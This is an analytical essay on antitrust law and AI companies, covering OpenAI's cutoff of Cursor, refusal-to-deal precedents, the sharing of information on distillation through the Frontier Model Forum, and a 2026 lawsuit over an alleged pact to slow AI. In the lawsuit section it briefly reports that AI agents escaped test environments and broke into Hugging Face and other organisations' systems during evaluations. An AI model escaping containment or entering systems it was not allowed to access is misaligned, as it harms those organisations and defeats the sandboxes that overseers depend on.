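Musk wrote on X, "I couldn't care less." Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, sounded more conciliatory and said the companies were talking, according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Within hours Anthropic, which competes with both companies but also partners with SpaceX, said it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's model traffic at only about 5 per cent.

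OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, or at least at the same time, OpenAI obtained stronger protections over how its models and their outputs may be used.

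### Why Black's distinction does not apply

Under Black's distinction, firms that combine to keep others from publishing cannot use the First Amendment as a defence. OpenAI acted alone, and its contract allowed it to leave, so it did not need the First Amendment to justify doing so.

Anthropic's response shows why the law treats the two situations differently. Anthropic saw that Cursor needed models and offered it more, which Anthropic could not have done if the leading AI companies had promised one another to drop Cursor.

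Some of the comparison with AP holds. Models are a raw material for Cursor, much as dispatches were for the *Chicago Sun*, and OpenAI competes with Cursor through Codex. Neither side mentions any government order or pressure. But the refusal kept nobody from publishing, since programmers could still write the same software in the same editor with a different model. A court order to keep supplying Cursor would also have gone beyond the 1945 decree.

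### When one firm's refusal is illegal

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), a soap manufacturer had told dealers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those who charged less. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may choose its own customers and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. OpenAI's notice falls comfortably within that rule. But a firm that recruits others to help enforce its refusal has made an agreement with them, which the rule does not cover. In 1960, the Court found such an agreement where the drug company Parke, Davis had used its wholesalers to cut off discounting retailers. If OpenAI had asked Anthropic to drop Cursor too, and Anthropic had agreed, *Colgate* would have protected neither company.

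The other limit is monopoly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the newspaper had turned away merchants who also advertised on local radio, and it claimed a right to select its customers. The Court accepted that right but called it "neither absolute nor exempt from regulation", and held that the paper could not use it to monopolise.

The evidence of purpose was unusually good. *United States v. Lorain Journal Co* (N.D. Ohio 1950), the trial court's opinion, records that numerous merchants gave up radio advertising, or plans for it, because of the policy. The newspaper also refused to run the station's programme listings as paid advertisements, though it printed some Cleveland stations' listings as news. It turned down a help-wanted advertisement for station staff as well. When merchants complained, the newspaper told some of them that the policy was meant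 to protect them.

The *Journal* would sell advertising space to the merchants it had refused if they stopped advertising on the radio. OpenAI did not ask Cursor to stop offering Claude or Grok. If OpenAI had told every maker of coding tools that they could have GPT models only by dropping Grok, the case would be much closer to *Lorain*, provided OpenAI had enough power for the threat to work.

Cursor's situation more closely resembles *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket valid on all four. The larger company ended the arrangement after Highlands refused a much smaller fixed share of the revenue. Highlands then tried to build its own package by buying the larger company's tickets at full retail price, but the company refused to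 sell them. Highlands' market share fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for Highlands. A company that refuses to sell to a competitor at its normal price, with no good explanation, appears to be giving up revenue to hurt that competitor.

According to Collins (2014), in lecture notes for Yale's antitrust course, a plaintiff in such a case must show that the seller ended a long-standing, profitable course of dealing with a competitor, intended to destroy competition, and gained or preserved monopoly power as a result.

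In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court also explained why it kept this exception narrow. It worried that forced sharing would give owners less reason to build valuable networks, and competitors less reason to build their own when they could use the owner's. Judges would also have to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and competitors forced to negotiate with one another might start to collude.

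*Trinko* left so little room for refusal-to-deal claims that Shulman (2010) used the subtitle of *Refusals to Deal*, a survey of the field, to ask whether anything was left. It did leave one distinction that helps customers of AI companies. Verizon did not otherwise sell the disputed services to the public, whereas the Aspen company sold lift tickets to anyone. AI companies sell API access to almost anyone with a credit card, so a court ordering them to serve one more customer would at least have a list price to start from.

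### How Cursor's case would have gone

SpaceX did not sue OpenAI. If it had, it would first have had to show that OpenAI had market power, and the suit would probably have failed there, because OpenAI shares the market for models with Anthropic, Google and others. Ramzanali and Wheeler call OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dominant. That may well be true of them as a group, but firms that share a market do not each have a monopoly.

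Truell's figure of 5 per cent makes matters worse for Cursor, because a company that has told the public it barely uses a supplier will find it hard to convince a judge that the supplier controls its market. But the figure covers only one customer, so it is not a market share. That customer has its own models to promote, and Truell was trying to reassure users during a dispute. Low traffic also does not prove that a model is unimportant, since a programmer might save an OpenAI model for the hardest problem of the week and send everything else to something cheaper.

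Cursor's best argument is its history of dealing with OpenAI, which had supplied it voluntarily for nearly four years. Verizon's competitors had no such history. But OpenAI had made that choice when Cursor was independent, and the contract allowed for a change of owner. OpenAI was also still willing to sell to Cursor's users, who could have entered their own API keys and paid the standard price. The Aspen company refused to allow Highlands roughly the same thing. The substitute was incomplete. Tom's Guide reports that a user's own key would not work with autocomplete, background agents, or several other features, and that a ChatGPT subscription would not cover the cost. Even so, it is hard to argue that OpenAI was sacrificing sales to injure Cursor while it offered to sell to Cursor's users.

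OpenAI also had an unusually well-supported business reason, because Musk had admitted the distillation under oath. It is fair to suspect that OpenAI wanted a competitive advantage too. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the consultancy IDC thought the withdrawal would strengthen Codex and turn access to models into "a competitive instrument". But a single firm with a genuine business reason will usually win even if it also welcomes the harm to its competitor.

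OpenAI came back once it had stronger terms on the use of its outputs, which fits its explanation because that use was the subject of its complaint. It may also have used the deadline to bargain for those terms, but suppliers are generally allowed to do that.

The availability of substitutes did not save AP, but it counts heavily in favour of a firm that acts alone. Cursor had Claude, with more capacity on the way, and Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX's AI division and released in July. Its users could even install OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor.

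Windsurf would have had a slightly better case. It got days of notice, while Cursor got two and a half months, and Kaplan openly cited competition as the reason. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was generally considered the leader in coding, though the top models were very close in quality. But Anthropic could say that it was short of computing power, and a company that moves scarce capacity from one paying customer to another does not obviously give up any profit. A firm without a monopoly can lawfully choose not to help a competitor, and a firm with one often can too.

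A strong case would need different facts. Suppose Arden has 75 per cent of the market instead of 40, rivals cannot easily enter, and Arden has sold to Quill at a profit for four years. Then Arden's own coding tool starts losing customers to Quill's. Arden closes Quill's account and refuses an offer to pay the list price, though it still sells to everyone else and half its server capacity is unused. Quill would then have every element in Collins's list, and Arden would struggle to give an innocent explanation.

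### Two newspaper companies against Google

Proof that a company has a monopoly does not always help the people who depend on that company. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, a federal trial judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. On 20 March 2026 he dismissed a suit by the owners of local news outlets in Arkansas and Mississippi, who accused Google of using its power over search to take over online news.

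The publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had sued in December 2023. They alleged, among other claims, that Google had tied search traffic to the supply of news articles, which it then republished and used to train AI. Google therefore controlled much of the traffic to their websites while using their reporting in products that might keep readers away.

Mehta held that the publishers had no standing to complain about the search market because they did not take part in it. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reports that the publishers said they traded news for traffic. In Mehta's view, websites were only letting Google copy their pages for free in the hope of getting clicks. Google does not sell places in its ordinary search results, so the publishers were "in no sense purchasers".

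The publishers certainly compete in the market for online news, but they failed to show that Google had monopoly power there. They calculated its share as 66 per cent by counting 767.8 billion visits to Google's main website and YouTube over a year, including visits unrelated to news. Mehta wrote that "no credible expert" would calculate a share this way, in a market with hundreds of competitors and low barriers to entry.

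The tying claim failed partly because the publishers had described it badly. They tried to correct it in a later brief, which the rules do not allow, and Mehta thought that even the corrected version named the wrong Google product. He also ruled that the publishers were 10 to 20 years too late to challenge Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, though he accepted that those purchases "may very well have been anticompetitive".

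Poor drafting may explain much of this, and a better complaint might get further, but the ruling on standing would be harder to overcome. A local paper may lose readers to Google's AI features, but a plaintiff can recover under section 2 only for harm to competition in a market where it buys, sells or competes. A publisher that gives its pages away in the hope of traffic does none of these in the search market. Frankfurter thought in 1945 that private control over news was a public harm in itself, yet the publishers here had no claim even though a proven monopolist had great influence over which news people found.

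### A duty not to discriminate

Ramzanali and Wheeler want legislation to fill this gap by barring AI model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A provider could not cut off a customer for competing with it in another market, or slow down competitors while speeding up its own products. It also could not use customers' data to copy their products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare AI models to railways, telegraphs and telephones, whose owners had to serve customers without discrimination.

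Windsurf is their main example, and Kaplan's explanation describes almost exactly what their rule would forbid. The rule would also cover Quill's slower queue.

Cursor is a harder case for them because so much depends on what counts as "unjust". If SpaceX's other companies had a record of breaking OpenAI's contracts, refusing to supply SpaceX looks like ordinary prudence. If OpenAI mainly wanted to help Codex, the refusal is what the rule is meant to stop. Both reasons probably applied, so a regulator would have to decide between them.

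The European Union already has a law of this general kind. The Digital Markets Act applies to very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", without requiring proof of a monopoly in each case. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, it prohibits discriminatory access and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products), but the Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services. Europe's rules on switching between cloud services would not have helped Cursor either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they protect a customer who wants to leave a provider, not one whose provider cuts it off.

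Security is the most serious objection to such a duty. OpenAI said that as models become more capable, it has "a new level of accountability" for how customers use Astra. A provider that discovers a customer is letting hackers use its model has to be able to act the same day, without first convincing a regulator that it is being fair. Any workable rule would therefore need exceptions for security and for breaches of contract. Providers would then have a strong incentive to describe commercial decisions as security decisions, and outsiders could rarely check.

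Price is a less dramatic problem but may be just as difficult. Suppose Arden sells its own coding tool for $20 a month, and a busy subscriber uses computing that would cost Quill $60 at the API price. Quill cannot match the offer without losing $40 on that subscriber. Arden may be trying to ruin Quill, or it may be counting on most subscribers using much less, as a gym does. Deciding whether this is discrimination would require working out what Arden charges itself, which is close to the price-setting that the Supreme Court, in *Trinko*, thought judges should avoid. Railways and telephone companies had specialised regulators for this work, and a duty for AI companies would need one too.

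The argument from *Trinko* about investment is weaker against this proposal than against a general duty to share, because Ramzanali and Wheeler would not cap prices and a provider could charge everyone a great deal. They also say that customers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before, so providers have plenty to gain from selling. The bigger danger is that a company would keep its best model for its own products and sell everyone else an older one on equal terms. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover models that a company uses but does not sell, which would bring it much closer to forced sharing.

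A required notice period would avoid most of these difficulties. Model companies could still set their own prices or refuse to sell, and the rule could exempt emergencies. Cursor's contract gave it two and a half months, which was enough time to start negotiating a new agreement. Windsurf had less than a week to find another supplier.

### Access for a user's own AI agent

The other proposal concerns the access that users of AI models need to services run by others. An AI agent carries out tasks for a person, such as comparing flights on several airlines' websites or filtering a social media feed. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) argues that large platforms are shutting these agents out. He reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce changed its terms to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using data from its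 messaging service, Slack.

Boulos thinks existing law can do little about this. Antitrust law corrects abuses of monopoly, but the blocking is common across the industry, and convention sustains it. Anti-discrimination laws don't help because the platforms treat everyone's agents equally badly. He wants people to have a legal right to their own data and to the systems they depend on, whatever tool they use.

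He has found a gap in antitrust law. When many firms refuse the same thing for their own separate reasons, the user may be no better off than under a boycott. But section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply because the firms have no agreement, and section 2 often doesn't apply because none of them is a monopolist. Black's distinction does not close this gap, and only a statute could.

Boulos also has an interest in the outcome, as head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents, and he says too little about what can go wrong. A shop that lets in an agent has to know whether the customer sent it and who pays if it orders the wrong thing. An agent with access to someone's messages can read what their friends wrote, even though the friends never agreed to that. Boulos supports the ACCESS Act, a bill in Congress that would make large platforms build interfaces through which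 outside agents could review, and possibly remove, the data held on a user. He notes that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users without permission, prompted the bill's first draft. The scandal is also a good reason to be careful about whom a platform has to let in.

The risk depends on what the agent does. Letting it download its owner's purchase history or delete an old account exposes few other people. Letting it rearrange a social media feed is more useful to many users but would conflict with the platform's editorial freedom under *Moody*, at least if the law made the platform itself display the rearranged feed.

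## AI companies sharing information to block model copying

OpenAI acted alone when it gave notice to Cursor, but it has been working with its two main competitors, Anthropic and Google, against Chinese developers that copy its models. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Boycotts often begin with competitors sharing information about unwanted customers, so whether this exchange leads to one depends largely on what else the companies do together.

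### What the companies found and what they share

According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

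A single request of this kind looks harmless. The copying became apparent when slight variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, some of which shared payment methods. A company that sees only its own traffic can miss a campaign spread across several suppliers. Anthropic says other companies that had seen the same behaviour helped it identify some of the culprits, so some sharing began before April.

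These are one company's findings about its competitors, but Toner, an outside expert who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thought the evidence was strong. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) agreed that Chinese companies were distilling American models but doubted that this was the main reason they kept up. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of training, but it can't be used to steal a whole model. In a later case, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

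All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined a voluntary agreement to exchange information about model weaknesses, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives likely attackers and their methods as examples of what members may share, and says that the Forum's procedures ensure compliance with antitrust law.

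Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, made the collaboration sound much more limited when he testified to Congress in June. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

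Meserole's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that competitors were uniting to clamp down on copying. His is more reliable, since he testified under oath and runs the Forum, while Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. But he had a reason to stress caution, because he was asking for clearer guidance on what companies may share, particularly about distillation (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also spoke only for the Forum, and the companies may talk to one another elsewhere.

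### No guidance yet

The government has encouraged the companies to cooperate without telling them how. In April the White House science office issued a memo on distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert, its commitments include sharing information with American AI companies and enabling them to coordinate. But the memo is only a policy statement, as The Next Web points out, and a company lawyer could not use it to determine what an engineer may send to a competitor.

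The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, 2026), and by August they had issued nothing on AI security (Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). A senior American official has since said that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether those collaborations are a problem (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In November, experts were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

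There is a precedent for federal antitrust guidance on sharing information about distillation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate warnings about cyberattacks. Congress turned that into a statute the following year, partly because the agencies could not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing. Guidance on distillation would have the same limit.

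### The Associated Press on both sides

AP also had trouble with copying. During the First World War, the British and French governments barred International News Service (INS), William Randolph Hearst's agency, from using their cables. INS took AP's war news from public bulletin boards and early editions of eastern newspapers, then telegraphed it to its own customers. Some of those in the West could print the news as early as AP's members there.

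In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court held that nobody could own the facts in a news story, but that AP could stop INS, a competitor, from selling AP's news while it was still fresh. The Court said INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". Anthropic has much the same complaint about developers who copy its model's answers to acquire the model's abilities quickly and cheaply.

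The 1918 decision would not help Anthropic much in court today because it rested on judge-made federal law that the Supreme Court abandoned twenty years later. Only a narrow version of its rule survives, in some states. Toner describes distillation mainly as a breach of contract and possibly as misuse of trade secrets.

Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in 1918, thought that knowledge was "free as the air to common use" once its owner had published it. He also suggested that a legislature might protect an agency's news from copying on the condition that the agency supply every paper that applied, at reasonable rates and without discrimination. No legislature set that condition, so AP was protected from copiers without having to serve everyone who applied.

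The decisions of 1918 and 1945 are consistent. In 1918 AP asked a court to stop a competitor, INS, from taking its news, and INS could argue its side before a judge. In 1945 nobody had taken anything, and the *Chicago Sun* was willing to pay, but AP's members had agreed among themselves on rules that kept it out.

Like AP in 1918, the AI companies object to being copied, but they would be acting together, as AP's members did before 1945. Black had already considered a group that acted together against copying in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the clothing case he cited against AP. Makers of expensive dresses wanted to stop cheaper firms from copying their designs, so they agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed up. Their guild sent inspectors into shops and ran its own tribunals to decide which dresses were copies. The Court unanimously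 ruled against the guild. Black wrote that even if copying had been illegal in every state, the manufacturers could not stop it by combining to restrain trade.

Sharing information about distillation is closer to International News Service v. Associated Press (1918) than to Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), as long as each company protects its own model and makes its own decisions. If the companies agree to refuse certain customers, the 1918 case no longer supports them, and the guild's loss in 1941 becomes the nearest precedent.

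### Sharing signs of abuse

Suppose Marlow, a start-up in Ohio, marks practice exams for schools. It buys access to models from Arden, Bexley and Croft through a cheap reseller, and sends each model 40,000 nearly identical requests every night. A Chinese developer that is copying all three models uses the same reseller.

Arden notices the traffic and sends the other two companies a description of it and the reseller's network addresses. Bexley finds the same pattern, calls Marlow, looks at some exam papers and leaves the account open. Croft has nobody free to check, so it blocks the reseller completely. Marlow has lost access to Croft but can still use Bexley, because each of the three companies made its own decision.

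The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers promised builders a fixed price for the cement needed for a particular job. When prices rose, some builders claimed the full amount for the same job from several makers and used the surplus elsewhere. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to detect the duplicate claims. The Court found this lawful because the information helped to prevent fraud and each maker could act on it or ignore it. The case is a good precedent for AI companies sharing warnings about fraudulent accounts.

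The companies still have to be careful about what they send. Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Hashing scrambles a prompt so that two companies can check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. The companies can share all of this without revealing prices or how much a customer spends. Sharing that information could weaken competition between them.

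Bexley's note of its telephone call to Marlow would be useful evidence if anyone later accused the three companies of a secret agreement.

### Agreeing on who counts as an abuser

The three companies might go further and agree on a definition of abusive distillation. As the government argued about the Trusted News Initiative, competitors who write a common definition have made a joint decision about part of their businesses. Whether that decision is lawful depends on its effect on competition, which depends heavily on how the definition is worded.

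Distillation is a standard technique. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it on commercial models in their research. Toner says that people in the field largely accept the academics' use, provided they aren't building a commercial competitor to the original. Whether distillation counts as abuse therefore depends partly on whether the customer is a competitor, just as AP's terms of admission depended partly on whether the applicant was one.

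Each company may refuse on its own to help build a competitor. But a shared definition of abuse would take a choice away from Croft, the smallest company. Croft might prefer to sell developers permission to train on its model's answers, and it could hardly do so after agreeing that such customers are abusers.

A definition based on deception would be much safer. Using false names or stolen cards is wrong whoever does it and whatever they plan to build. Marlow opened its accounts in its own name and is not building a model, so it could defend itself against the charge. That defense matters because, as Toner warns, measures against distillation are likely to catch some legitimate customers.

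### Agreeing to ban named customers

If the companies keep a common list and each promises to close the account of anyone on it, they have agreed to a group boycott. Suppose Arden puts Marlow on the list by mistake. Bexley can phone Marlow and look at the exam papers, but it has promised to close the account whatever it finds. Marlow then has to find a model in the remaining 10 per cent of the market or download one.

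The agreement might not be illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a shop as automatically illegal. It said an expulsion could be automatically illegal if the group had market power or exclusive control of something the target needed to compete. Arden, Bexley and Croft together have 90 per cent of the market, so they would be in a weak position under any test.

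The companies would also struggle to explain why they needed the promise, because it makes a difference only when one of them would not have banned a fraudulent customer on its own.

Just Security argues that if several American models are about equally good, a Chinese developer may need access to only one of them, so a single careless company can undo the others' efforts to block copying. This is a serious argument for acting together, but the dressmakers could have made the same argument about a single shop that stocked copies.

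A list of banned customers would probably grow, too. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying other people's conversations with a model as a way to copy it that is hard to block. The buyer has no account to close, so the companies might be tempted to blacklist whoever sold the conversations, much as the guild punished shops for selling dresses that someone else had copied.

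The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also separates warnings from boycotts, though not very neatly. It would protect companies that exchange information in good faith about certain security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by firms they control, that seriously threatens national security. This protection would not permit "boycotting".

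But a separate clause would protect agreements to limit the release or use of AI if the companies notify the Justice Department first, and the words about boycotting do not apply to that clause. Companies that share a blacklist could argue that they had only agreed to limit use. The sponsors seem not to have intended this, since Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists boycotts among the conduct that would remain illegal. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so Marlow might never learn of one. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

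### What the excluded developers lose

A developer cut off for distillation loses a supply of answers from its competitors' models. It can still train and publish a model, as the Chinese companies do, so in that sense nobody has kept it from publishing.

But the *Sun* also came out every morning without AP's news, so this alone would not excuse a boycott. It would help the companies more in disputing the amount of harm. Toner says that public information does not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, and a plaintiff would have to supply that evidence.

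Editorial freedom would not help AI companies much if they promised one another to refuse suspected copiers. They sell the same answers to almost everyone else, and a court could forbid the promise without changing their models' answers.

### Security as a defence

The case for stopping distillation rests on security as well as money. Meserole explained that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A copy that is good at finding software flaws might then help an attacker whom the original would have refused, and anyone can use it if its developer publishes the weights. Meserole also told Congress that the American lead had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months, and that he did not think this was unrelated to distillation.

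Antitrust law gives this argument little weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because under the rule of reason courts consider only an agreement's effect on competition.

The companies' commercial motive might therefore serve them better in court. They could argue that if competitors can copy a new model within weeks, nobody will spend as much on the next one, which is an argument about competition. The dressmakers lost with a similar argument in 1941, but courts have since become more willing to consider complaints about free riders. The companies would still have to justify a joint ban when each could protect its investment by banning copiers itself.

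Official encouragement would not excuse a boycott either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not defend themselves by showing that government officials had known and approved. Congress could instead have the government identify the copiers, as it would under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill described by The Next Web. A company on an official list would at least know who had put it there and could challenge the decision.

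### Who could sue

The Chinese developers would have difficulty suing under American antitrust law. Foreign companies can sue under the Sherman Act, but a 1982 statute excludes foreign trade other than imports unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court held that buyers who had overpaid abroad could not sue in America if their losses were independent of the cartel's effect on American prices.

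A developer in Beijing that loses access to Claude is harmed in Beijing, so its best argument in an antitrust suit would be that it sells its own models to Americans and lost American customers because the boycott made those models worse. It would then have to explain the fraudulent accounts. A plaintiff's own misconduct does not automatically defeat an antitrust claim, but Anthropic could countersue for breach of contract and demand to see what the developer did with several million answers. The developer would also struggle to show that an agreement between AI companies had harmed it, because Anthropic already refuses to sell in China.

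An American company would have fewer of these problems. Marlow is the more sympathetic example, but SpaceX has the money for a long lawsuit. Its AI business competes with the Forum's members but does not belong to the Forum, and Musk has admitted that it distilled OpenAI's models. There is no sign that the members have agreed to refuse it access. If they did, the Senate bill would probably not protect them, because its clause on distillation covers only the four named countries and firms those countries control.

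SpaceX could also complain that it is excluded from the warnings about distillation that Frontier Model Forum members share with one another, which are useful to any company that sells access to a model. That complaint would resemble the *Sun*'s more closely than any a copier could make. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with outsiders, beginning with other leading AI developers, which would largely remove the complaint.

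## The 2026 lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI

Companies can warn one another about copiers and still compete to build the next model. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow that competition. The companies allegedly promised to restrain themselves, and they gave public safety as the reason.

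### From an open letter to a lawsuit

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories included high-ranking employees of several leading companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

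Real incidents supported the worry. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models got into the working systems of three organisations during evaluations.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that the leading companies coordinate to limit the rate of progress, so that each could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He saw the antitrust problem and wrote that the government should mediate these discussions, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

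Musk replied within about an hour, "Dario is right." Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, gives the plaintiffs' account of the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

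Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they live in Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act and ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

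The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

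By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. According to Levine, OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October, and the first case conference was set for 23 December. In early December there was no sign that a judge had ruled on the claim. The defence described below is one the companies could raise under the law, not a summary of their filings.

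### Whether anyone agreed

An agreement under section 1 requires what the Supreme Court has called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The parties need not sign anything or meet in secret. The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a good precedent for the plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to stop supplying their best films to later-run cinemas that charged less than 25 cents in the evening or showed those films in double bills. The distributors largely went along. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other, but the Court thought it enough that they had joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".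 Amodei's essay also invited concerted action, and every company could read the others' replies.

But the distributors changed their contracts, while the executives, so far as the public record shows, mostly expressed opinions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They cited a newspaper report in which one chief executive said that entering a neighbour's territory might make money but would not be right. The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. A plaintiff now has to allege facts that suggest an agreement and that separate decisions would not explain just as easily.

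Each AI company also has its own reasons to slow down. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training in September after its agents again escaped from a test environment. The escape gave OpenAI enough reason to pause without a promise from Google to do the same.

The plaintiffs answer that the companies themselves have described slowing alone as too costly. The July letter comes close to saying so. The American law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to delay some potentially dangerous work on its own if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a company will not slow down alone and then slows down alongside its competitors, a promise among them is a plausible explanation. The inference is strong, but it requires an actual slowdown, and the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay appeared.

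It is also unclear what the companies are supposed to have promised. An illegal agreement can be loose, but a company could not work out from "pace the frontier" whether to release its next model in March or in June. The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July. If those people were designing a common test for agents that might escape, the meetings resemble ordinary standard-setting. If they compared training schedules or release dates, the plaintiffs have most of the evidence they need. Only the companies' own records can settle this, so a great deal depends on whether the judge lets the case reach discovery, when the companies must hand them over.

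The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest. By the plaintiffs' own account, executives of the other three companies signed the July letter, and Lehane named only those three as working together. The case against SpaceXAI therefore rests on Musk's post, but people often endorse things on X without binding their companies.

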